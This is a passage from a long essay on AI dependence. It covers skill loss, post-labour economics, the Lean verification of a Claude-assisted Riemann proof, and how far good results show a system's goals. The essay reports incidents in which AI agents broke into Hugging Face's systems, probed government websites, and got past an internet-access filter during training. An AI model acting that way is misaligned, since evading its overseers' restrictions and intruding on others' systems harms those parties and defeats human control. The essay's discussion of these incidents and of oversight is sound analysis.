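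The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been a temporary effect that disappears once the tool is gone. If so, the doctors had become less attentive without losing their skill, and withdrawing the tool would do little harm. The Norwegian study is more relevant to an operator because it measures performance after withdrawal. But its doctors had used the tool for only months and had kept doing every examination themselves, so they had had much more practice than a pension analyst who has not chosen an investment in fifteen years.

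A separate problem is that some people may never learn the skill at all. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers, most of them junior, learn an unfamiliar software library, and randomly assigned half of them to work with an AI assistant. The assisted group was not significantly faster, and averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Those who used the assistant to understand the code learned more than those who had it write the code for them. The experiment involved one short task and an immediate quiz, so it cannot show whether the gap would last. It does suggest how an organisation that keeps hiring might still fail to replace the skills of the people who leave.

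*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar pattern across controlled experiments. AI help often improves the work people do with it but leaves their unaided ability unchanged or worse, and the outcome varies a great deal with how they interact with the system. The paper does not claim that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. It notes that companies' usage records show people applying skills they already have, and reveal much less about whether they are forming new ones. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors trained with AI later did better in independent work than doctors trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors.

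Outside the workplace, people may hand over judgement as well as tasks. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma and colleagues, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs of disempowerment, such as exchanges that might leave a user with a distorted view of reality. Severe cases of this kind were rare, but at the same rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Fewer conversations showed signs that harm had happened than showed a risk of it.

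Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and carried very little of this risk. This is consistent with the programming experiment, because a programmer who lets Claude write all her code may learn nothing about the code and still keep a sound view of the world. The study covered one company's product for one week and did not test what users could do without Claude.

The evidence that people lose skills they already had is mixed and comes from small studies of a single medical procedure. The evidence that people learn less when AI does the work for them is somewhat stronger. An institution that plans to stay able to work without AI if it fails therefore has more reason to worry that recruits won't learn the necessary skills than that experienced staff will lose them.

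### Skills that people gave up without harm

A fair objection is that people have been losing skills for centuries and are mostly better off. Few adults can make a candle, shoe a horse or find a square root by hand. Pocket calculators probably made many people worse at arithmetic, yet hardly anyone thinks shops and laboratories should go back to pencil and paper. On this view, fund management may be one more skill that people can safely leave to machines.

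Depending on a calculator does little harm because people can check it and replace it. A shopkeeper who gets a total of 4,000 for three loaves of bread knows something has gone wrong, and she can redo the sum on her phone. If one manufacturer goes out of business, she can buy from another. Plenty of people can still do long division, so it matters little if she forgets how.

Losing a skill may be tolerable, up to a point, if people can either check the work they depend on or get it from someone else. A town that has filled in its wells can't easily replace the water company, but a laboratory can test the water every day, so the town will know quickly if something is wrong. A client may be unable to check a translation from Korean, but can send the text to a second translator who has never met the first.

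The pension system does badly on both, since its results take decades to appear and a rival system trained in much the same way might share its faults. The objection is right about many uses of AI, including much programming. It is weaker for systems whose results appear slowly and whose suppliers are similar. Lost human skill would also be hardest to replace in those systems.

### OpenAI's pauses as a test of withdrawal

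In 2026 OpenAI provided some evidence on whether an operator can still stop. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's computers in July, the company paused some of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

A larger pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference with tool use means running a finished model that can act through other software. The Associated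 Press connected the pause with earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. It also reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

These decisions show that a leading developer could still interrupt work that mattered to it, despite strong competition. The August pause was a fairly easy test, since delaying a training run mostly postpones a future product. The September announcement went further because it covered running models as well as training them. OpenAI's researchers had been using more agent-workdays than human ones, so the company would have lost some of its current labour by giving up tool use on its best models. But people still directed the research, and they could presumably still carry it on with older models and by doing more of the work themselves.

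A society would find stopping harder. OpenAI's managers could give one order to one organisation, and the company bore most of the immediate losses. A country whose hospitals, banks and pension agencies all ran on AI systems would need thousands of operators to act together, and much of the harm would fall on patients and pensioners. Each operator would also have a reason to wait, since a bank that was alone in switching off its systems would lose customers to the others. A hospital couldn't pause for a month, as a laboratory can with a training run, because it would have to keep treating patients while it retrained its staff.

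OpenAI also had incidents to react to. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. The pension agency might get no such warning and would then have to decide to stop without an emergency to justify the expense.

The agency could at least measure how hard it would be to do without the system before it had to. It could run part of the fund without the system for a week every year, much as Bainbridge proposed that operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift. The exercise would give the analysts practice and show which procedures no longer worked without the system. It would also cost money, and the better the system performed, the harder it would be for the agency to justify the expense to the treasury.

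## Whether an economy could stop needing human work

A week of practice each year would keep the pension agency's analysts capable only if the agency continued to employ them. The argument's third premise is that the economy would no longer need the analysts or any other workers.

### Two measures of how far people are needed

In a post-labour economy, only a small share of productive tasks need a person. The labour share, the part of all income that people earn by working, is also small. The rest of income goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land and other property.

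These quantities don't always move together. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates both for private business in the United States.

| Year | Tasks done by machines | Labour share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 65% |
| 1975 | 55% | 67% |
| 2000 | 72% | 67% |
| 2023 | 81% | 58% |

On these estimates, people went from doing two-thirds of the tasks to about a fifth, but their share of income fell by only seven percentage points. Businesses couldn't do without the remaining tasks and had to pay people to do them. The task figures are rough because the two economists measured automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool questions, a method they call a "heroic measurement".

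An economy can have high unemployment and still need human work. About a quarter of American workers had no job in 1933, but production would have stopped if the other three-quarters had stayed at home. Commonplace's *Work Will Always Matter* quotes predictions of both high unemployment and a post-labour economy. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted unemployment of 10–20% within one to five years. Elon Musk had described a post-labour economy in 2023, when he said that "there will come a point where no job is needed", though people could still work for personal satisfaction.

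A country with a three-day working week still needs people to work those three days, so working less doesn't make a society post-labour. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) suggests testing whether an economy needs human work by considering what would happen if half of all workers stopped. Today the economy would collapse, but in the economy the paper describes, nobody would miss them.

### How wages could stop growing while output does not

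Restrepo, an economist at Yale, starts from two premises. One is that computers, with machines to control where necessary, eventually become able to do every kind of valuable work at some finite cost in computing power, or compute. The other is that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. For any kind of work, he writes

X = L + Q ÷ α,

where X is the amount of work done, L is the part people do, Q is the compute devoted to it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. A high α means that computers can do the job but only at great expense.

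He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy or running deliveries, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. Supplementary work is valued by people, but growth doesn't depend on it. He suggests that crafts, hospitality and the work of academic economists may be examples.

Restrepo argues that computers end up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work, although people may work alongside them, because the number of people is limited. If deliveries were left to people, for example, the number of deliveries would stay roughly fixed while everything else multiplied, and eventually it would be worth using almost any amount of compute to make more of them. People therefore could not keep any kind of bottleneck work to themselves by specialising in what they do relatively best, as countries do in trade.

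From then on, workers compete with compute. If a warehouse can buy a day's planning from an AI system for $90, it won't pay a human planner more than $90 for the same work. If it needs twice as much planning, it can rent more compute, so extra demand doesn't push up the planner's wage. The wage doesn't fall to zero, because hiring the planner frees compute for other uses. If replacing a potter with AI would cost $80 a day, pottery may be left to people, but only while a potter earns less than that.

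In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is now the economy's whole supply of compute, H is all human work measured by the compute it saves, and A is the output from each unit of compute. Workers earn A × H between them, and their share of income is H ÷ (Q + H). As Q grows, output grows with it, but workers' earnings stay where they are.

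Suppose that A is 1, H is 60 and Q is 40, so that labour earns 60 out of an output of 100. If Q then grows to 9,940, output is 10,000 and labour still earns 60. Its share has fallen from 60% to 0.6%, though no wage has fallen. Output would take about 48 years to grow this much at 10% a year, and about 233 years at 2%. If the imagined country's pension agency collected a tenth of all wages, its revenue would stay at 6 while the income of the owners of compute rose from 40 to 9,940.

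Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that wages can rise even as the labour share falls. Restrepo shows that in his model workers as a group never earn less than they would in an economy without AI. If they did, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and be better off. But he admits that the argument weakens if the zone has to compete with everyone else for land or energy. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) add in *Discussion* that the argument compares full automation with no automation, so it doesn't show that workers would gain by moving from today's partly automated economy to a fully automated one.

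Individual workers can lose income even if the economy still needs human work. If compute is scarce, employers automate gradually and people have time to change jobs. If compute is plentiful and the obstacle is knowing how to automate a task, wages can drop as soon as someone finds out how. Workers who can't move to another task then lose the extra pay they earned because workers like them were scarce.

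The end state seems a long way off, judging by Restrepo's own figures. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and the economy's computers at 10²¹ in total. The brains of eight billion people would therefore have at least 80,000 times the computers' total capacity. But replacing a worker may take far less compute than imitating a brain, so labour's share of income could collapse well before computers matched that capacity.

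Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will keep growing as it has. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year in 1994–2003 but by 4% a year in 2015–2018, though the chips used for AI kept improving for longer. They cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which estimated that employing people for them would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

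### Tasks that hold back the rest

Jones and Tonetti reach very different results by allowing that machines may never take over some essential tasks. They compare production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. A hospital that gets unlimited free diagnoses but no more nurses can't treat many more patients.

They calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

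(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)),

where s is the share of spending that went on those tasks beforehand, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. They set σ at 0.3, which means that substitution is difficult. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so infinite productivity in software would raise output by less than 1%. Doing the same for all the mental work that someone could do at a computer, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by only 18%. These results depend heavily on σ. At 0.75, automating the same mental work would more than triple output.

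In the long run, labour's share of income depends on how many tasks are left to people. If people must always do 5% of tasks, the labour share rises towards 100%, because everything machines make becomes so cheap that nearly all spending goes on the work people do. If machines eventually do everything, the labour share falls to zero, as it does in Restrepo's model. If the tasks left to people dwindle but never disappear, the labour share settles at around 64%.

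People might not know for a long time which of these futures they were in. When Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues the historical pace of automation, growth follows almost the same path in all three cases for 75 years, and average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. When they assume instead that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, their equations give infinite incomes by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result mainly shows that growth would become too fast for the model to describe. The paper is preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti call the simulations speculative.

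Restrepo and his critics therefore agree about much of the economics, but disagree about whether growth depends on any task that machines will never be able to do. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers can invert a matrix (a routine calculation) almost instantly, while people still decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to stay human for at least several decades include rewiring a renovated building, calming a patient with dementia during the night and playing professional sport. A good enough robot might learn to do the wiring, but sport is different because spectators want to watch people.

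### Services that people want from other people

Some work might keep its value even if machines could do it perfectly, because customers care who does it. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) gives the best case for this view before rejecting it. Imagine a person whose satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods, L is the quantity of human services, and e is about 2.718. Machine-made goods can give this person up to ten times as much satisfaction as human services. But each extra unit of either adds less than the one before, and machines can multiply while people can't. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect what one more unit is worth to the buyer, human services take 9% of spending when K is 1, about half when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10. Someone with a warehouse full of everything else would rather have a concert ticket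 than a second warehouse.

The calculation assumes that machines will only make more of the same goods. Forethought replies that they will also invent new ones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would tire of extra horses, cheese and yurts, and would eventually spend nearly all their income on singers. But new goods such as cars and smartphones were invented, and singers still receive very little of what people spend. Coca-Cola's original drink similarly fell from more than half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today, because other companies kept inventing alternatives.

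Human services also take up the customer's time. Going to a concert means giving up whatever entertainment machines could offer that evening, so people might turn down some human performances even if they were free. Arts, entertainment and recreation also make up only 1.1% of the American economy now, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%. Forethought concludes that a taste for human work will probably slow the fall in the labour share without reversing it. Even if the share stayed high, a few star performers might earn most of it.

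### New expertise and the supervision of AI

Automation doesn't always reduce wages. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two American occupations that computers changed over about four decades. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their numbers fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their numbers rose by 175%.

Their explanation is that software took over the easier part of the accounting clerks' work, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the job, and those who could do it earned more. For inventory clerks, software took over the difficult part, tracking and pricing. Many more people could do what was left, so employers could pay less. They found the same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018.

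New technology also creates new kinds of expertise. About 60% of American employment in 2018 was in specialities that did not exist in 1940. This is good evidence against the idea that there is a fixed amount of work to do, but it comes from a period when machines could do only some of the work. Autor and Thompson concede that they developed their theory for automation at the margin. They also take seriously a scenario in which AI can do everything better and more cheaply than people, and human labour loses all its scarcity value.

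In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades and people to spend more and more of their working time controlling AI systems. Their forecast covers advanced AI but not "superintelligent" AI, an idea they consider incoherent as usually conceived. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people turned to mental work when machines replaced their muscles, and asks what work would be left for them once machines did the mental work too.

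Supervision would be valuable work if people could do it well, and that depends on how much of a system's behaviour they can understand or check. Suppose the pension system makes 10,000 decisions a year, of which 20 would each lose $1 million. A supervisor who can recognise half the bad decisions saves the fund $10 million a year. A supervisor who can't tell good decisions from bad, and blocks one in a hundred at random, would do more harm than good, because on average she would stop one bad decision every five years and block about a hundred good ones every year.

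Chess players have seen a supervising role disappear. Autor and Thompson recount that, for a short time, a person and a computer playing together could beat either alone. The computers then improved until the person had nothing to add. A law could still require a human signature on every forestry sale, which would protect the official's salary without giving her any real control. If people can understand the systems or test them reliably, supervision could be one of the bottlenecks, and supervisors could earn a good living from it. The cost of checking would then limit how much work firms could safely automate.

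### Employment, income and adoption in 2026

No economy in late 2026 is close to being post-labour. Autor and Thompson put labour's share of the value that industrialised countries produce at roughly 60%. For that share to fall to 6%, output would have to grow tenfold while total wages stayed the same.

Kovac (2026) reports in *The Economy Grew 2.2% Last Year* that the United States, with a labour force of 158 million, added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, and that labour's share of income had reached its lowest point in 78 years of records. She presents this as evidence that employment no longer grows with the economy. But on Jones and Tonetti's figures, the labour share fell by nine percentage points between 2000 and 2023, mostly before language models were widely used. Hiring can also slow for a year for reasons unrelated to AI, such as high interest rates or lower immigration, and employers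 still added more jobs than they cut in 2025.

AI developers have gone unusually far in adopting their own systems, but even they still need people to direct the research and to step in during longer tasks. Most firms' work suits AI less well than software development does.

Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still be working for a living in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but they are less sure about 2040 and 2050. An institution could become dependent on AI well before the economy could stop needing human work. For example, a country's pension agency might have nobody who still knows how to run the fund, even while the country is badly short of nurses and electricians.

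## Checking an answer without following the reasoning

A supervisor who cannot follow a system's reasoning may still be able to check its answers, and for some problems checking an answer is far easier than finding one. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, a person could divide 8,051 by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and would succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Someone given the answer, 83 and 97, can confirm it with one multiplication.

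The gap between finding factors and checking them grows with the size of the numbers. If the two factors are primes of 50 digits each, trying every prime at a rate of a trillion a second would take far longer than the universe has existed. Cleverer methods are much faster but still need a computer. A clerk could check the answer by hand in a day or two, since it takes 2,500 single-digit multiplications and some addition. The clerk doesn't have to know where the factors came from, because the multiplication would be equally good evidence if a lucky guesser or a known liar had supplied them.

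A proof can settle a claim about infinitely many cases, which multiplication can't do. It is a chain of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Finding a proof may take centuries, but checking a single step takes no insight if it is written out in enough detail.

### A proof that nobody had read

In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about the zeta function, which is

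ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

when the real part of s is greater than 1. Here s is a complex number, a point on a plane whose horizontal coordinate is its real part. Mathematicians extend the function to every other point except s = 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis is that all those other zeros have real part 1/2, so that they lie on one vertical line. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) mentions a database of more than 103 billion of them, every one on the line. That still proves nothing about the next one.

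On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis after about six weeks of work. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he built on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which settles a similar question in a simpler branch of mathematics but uses a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that technique with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end and that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had contributed.

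He released code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it, but no readable proof. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the code's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. For comparison, Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company Axiom Math needed about 16 million lines to put the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into Lean.

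The next day the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems, declared "full confidence" in the proof in a joint statement quoted by Mint (2026). The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* describes a much slower check, of the 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees studied that proof for four years and ended up "99% sure". Thomas Hales, who co-wrote the proof, then led a project from 2003 to 2014 to have a computer check it.

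### What the checkers confirmed

Lean represents a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. Suppose f is a proof of "if P, then Q" and p is a proof of P. Then the expression f(p) is a proof of Q, and to check it, a computer only has to confirm that p has the type f takes as input. Alpöge's code consists of such expressions and shorthand that expands into them.

In Lean, a large program called the elaborator expands the shorthand, and a small one called the kernel checks every step of the result. As long as the kernel is sound, a mistake in the elaborator can't get a false theorem accepted, so people can focus on checking the kernel. Xataka compares it to an auditor who confirms that the accounts add up without knowing the business.

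Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. The joint statement, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), addresses each question in order.

| Question | What the reviewers relied on |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement correct? | The version already in Mathlib, which experts had examined |
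| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's own kernel and several separately written checkers accepted it |

The last question matters because Lean has had bugs, including some in the kernel. So the reviewers exported the proof to a plain file, which could not run any malicious code hidden in the original, and gave the file to checkers written by different programmers. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a log of his runs. A checker called nanoda accepted the proof in just under 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, accepted it in a little over three. A third, lean4lean, stopped on five of the 175,187 files because they exceeded a limit on the number of steps, but accepted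 them once he raised the limit. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), some of his checks were still running on 22 November, including the official kernel's check of the full export.

More checkers add confidence only if their faults are independent, as with the two systems predicting the price of the pension fund's forests. Hindustan Times points out that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to recur in a version written in another language. But all the versions follow the same logical rules, so they would share any flaw in those rules. Con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, address this with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem. Those proofs still rely on standard set theory, an assumption most mathematicians already make.

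A dishonest or careless proof can also pass by assuming what it is supposed to prove. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Alpöge's five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. None of these axioms is about the zeta function. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as one, and the third, a form of the axiom of choice, lets them pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.

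### The judgement left to people

A kernel can establish that some code proves the statement at the top of a file, but a person has to read that statement to judge whether it matches what people meant by the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. If the code defined "zeta function" slightly wrongly, it might prove an easy theorem instead. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, users discuss claimed proofs that depend on an altered statement or an extra axiom. They recommend putting the intended statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and the reviewers of Alpöge's proof did so.

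In Mathlib, the Riemann hypothesis is the statement that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement is short, but the symbol ζ stands for many layers of definitions. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a project to write these definitions and the formal statement well before Alpöge had a proof, so they were not written to fit it. The same project used them to prove a known theorem about prime numbers, which would have been hard if the definitions were badly wrong. Sutherland also tested whether Alpöge's result yielded a different statement known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

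It helped that the conjecture was one exact sentence that specialists had discussed for 167 years. In September OpenAI had announced a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. Its proof passed Lean too, but Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians still disagreed about whether it answered the original question. OpenAI's version allowed an outside force to act on the fluid.

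### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

The reviewers knew that the hypothesis was true before they knew why, partly because the proof was so long. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length of the written version as 60,000 pages. Alpöge had earlier said it was over 250,000 pages, but on 23 November he said that figure was a joke. Two days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter Lean proofs of the same results, with about 300,000 and 76,000 lines (Techno-Science, *Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). At ten seconds a line, a full-time reader would need about 24 years to read the original and between five and six weeks to read the shortest version.

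Reading every line still would not make the overall argument clear. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, working with several AI systems, wrote a 265-page account of the ideas, but some intermediate results in it still lacked a readable proof. On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note on the central argument, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). But International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understood the proof. No journal had published a complete readable version. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

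Long before AI, mathematicians relied on proofs they did not fully understand. In Vice's *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong*, Buzzard said in 2019 that no one, alive or dead, knew every detail of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. People accepted it because senior mathematicians did. Peter Scholze, one of the most admired mathematicians alive, asked for a Lean check of his own proof because it was too complex for him to be sure of it (Quanta Magazine, 2021). Hardwig held that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. For Alpöge's proof, the chain ended with a computation that anyone with a powerful enough computer could repeat, which in one way is better than an eminent person's word.

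For some purposes it is enough to know that the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis holds, then…", and these no longer need their first clause. One of them limits how far the number of primes up to x can differ from a standard estimate. For x of 2,657 or more, the difference is less than

√x × ln x ÷ 8π,

where ln is the natural logarithm. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula guarantees that the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million. Nobody has to understand Alpöge's proof to use this.

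People who don't know why the Riemann hypothesis is true are worse off when the question changes. The checked theorems also cover related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but not the wider classes for which mathematicians expect something similar. Someone who understood the argument might see at once whether it extends to those classes, or which step would fail. Everyone else has to ask for another proof and wait. Knowing that a proof is correct also doesn't, by itself, show people how it connects different branches of mathematics. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, told Scientific American before the checks were finished that a correct and understood proof would be "something like a Rosetta Stone" between those branches, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

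The pension official would have the same difficulty if she knew for certain that selling the forests in March was right, but not why. She could justifiably approve that sale. But if timber prices were a little higher in April and another forest was for sale, she would know no more than before about what the fund should do.

### What a proof about the forestry sale would need

This method, called formal verification, would suit some of the agency's work well. Mehta notes that engineers use it on chip designs and that researchers in France have used it to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. Lean FRO's website lists a Microsoft project that verifies cryptographic code with Lean. In all these cases, a statute or technical standard already sets exact rules. The agency could similarly require a proof that its software pays every pensioner the amount the law prescribes, or that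 no trade can take timber above 5% of the fund.

To prove that the forestry sale was in the pensioners' interest, the agency would first have to define that interest formally. It might begin with "the fund pays every promised pension for forty years". A fund could meet that definition while inflation halved what the pensions would buy, or by charging young workers ruinous contributions. The agency could add clauses about inflation and contributions, but then it would have to decide how much workers should pay to spare pensioners a given loss, and logic cannot settle people's disagreements about that. The proof would not cover anything the agency forgot to include. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) acknowledge that even writing down safety objectives formally can be difficult for complex tasks.

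The agency would also need a model of the world. No investment is safe in every possible future, so the theorem would have to be about probabilities, and the probabilities have to come from somewhere. Suppose the forests are worth $100 million, and that selling them would leave the fund with $102 million after a year's interest. If it keeps them, they will be worth $130 million if timber prices rise and $70 million if prices fall. With p as the probability of a rise, keeping them gives an average of

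130p + 70(1 − p) = 70 + 60p

million dollars. If p is 0.5, the average is $100 million and the fund does better to sell. If p is 0.6, it is $106 million and the fund does better to keep them. A kernel would accept either conclusion, given the corresponding value of p, and could not tell anyone which value was right. That depends on house building, forest fires, trade policy and what other funds are about to do.

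Most tasks are more like the forestry sale than the Riemann hypothesis. A doctor deciding whether a frail patient should have an operation has no formula for what makes a life worth having and no exact model of the patient's heart. Mathematics is unusual because its objects have exactly the properties that follow from their definitions, so a correct proof can't fail because of a mistake about the world.

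AI will probably make proofs much cheaper. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Superinteressante that verifying a piece of software used to cost ten times as much as building it, so people did it only where mistakes would be very serious. He also said that Buzzard had planned to spend five years putting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and that AI then did it in 11 days. With cheaper proofs, the agency could verify more of its software, but it would still have to define the pensioners' interest and forecast timber prices.

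In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitively test. If he is right, AI systems may improve fastest at work that can be checked exactly, and their success there may tempt people to trust them with work that can't be. The kernel would have accepted Alpöge's proof whatever goal Claude had been pursuing, so even a long record of verified theorems would be little evidence of how Claude would run a pension fund.

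### A theorem about accuracy and trust

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at the same time, as they define those terms. A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer, though it may abstain by replying "don't know". A group of people trusts it if everyone in the group assumes it is accurate, with or without good reason. It is human-level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. An agency that can't check a system's answers might want one that is never wrong, but if the agency trusts such a system, there is at least one problem that a person can provably solve and the system has no chance of solving.

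The simplest version of the proof concerns a system A that judges whether computer programs always stop. It assumes that A itself always finishes and gives the same answer each time. Someone then writes a program G that works like this:

1. Ask A whether G always stops.
2. If A answers "yes", run for ever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

If A answered "yes", G would run for ever and the answer would be false. An accurate system therefore can't answer "yes", so G goes to the third line and stops. Because G stops, "no" would also be false, and A has to abstain. People who trust A can follow this argument and conclude that G stops, so they have solved a problem that A cannot solve. Anyone who thinks A might be wrong can't draw that conclusion, because A might answer "yes" and send G into an endless loop.

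The argument builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. The full version also covers systems that answer partly at random. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning problems and to determining whether a program will ever enter a harmful state. A variant covers systems whose probabilities only have to be within 25 percentage points of the truth.

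This implies little in practice. Under Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, a system lacks human-level reasoning if it fails to solve one peculiar problem, even if it outperforms people at everything else. They say such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The system only abstains on G, which would not harm a pension fund that used it. A developer could train a new system to solve G, but somebody could then write another program that defeats the new system.

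People have a similar limitation. If someone asks an honest woman, "Will you do anything other than answer yes to this question?", she can't truthfully say yes or no. She stays silent, and everyone else can see that the correct answer was yes. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior in general.

The theorem might matter more if a law required an accurate AI system to certify every program as harmless before anyone ran it. Some programs would call the certifying system, as G does, and the system would have to refuse to certify some harmless ones. Panigrahy and Sharan tentatively suggest that such calls may become plausible as systems take on more general work.

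The reviewers of the Riemann proof trusted a few small checkers and a definition that people had read, so they never had to assume that Claude was accurate. The pension agency has no such checkers or definition for the forestry sale.

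## What good behaviour shows about a system's goals

The pension agency has no proof that the forestry sale was right, but it has fifteen years of results. People accept many things on that kind of evidence. Most passengers couldn't explain what keeps an aircraft in the air, but they board because aircraft hardly ever crash.

### The case for judging by results

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend this habit for computer simulations. They argue that a person can justifiably believe a simulation's result without following the steps that produced it, if the simulation is reliable, meaning it produces trustworthy results most of the time. They call this theory computational reliabilism and illustrate it with an example from Goldman. If a reliable espresso machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine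 was luck.

Somebody still has to show that the process is reliable, and Durán and Formanek describe four kinds of evidence for this. Engineers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and compare its results with measurements. They can build quite different models of the same thing and see whether the results agree, as one group did with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. They can look at the program's past successes and failures. They can also ask experts, though Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion weak evidence on its own. Each kind of evidence needs further evidence to support it, and they admit they can't say where this ends.

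*Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the theory to algorithms in general, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) uses it to defend medical AI whose workings doctors cannot see.

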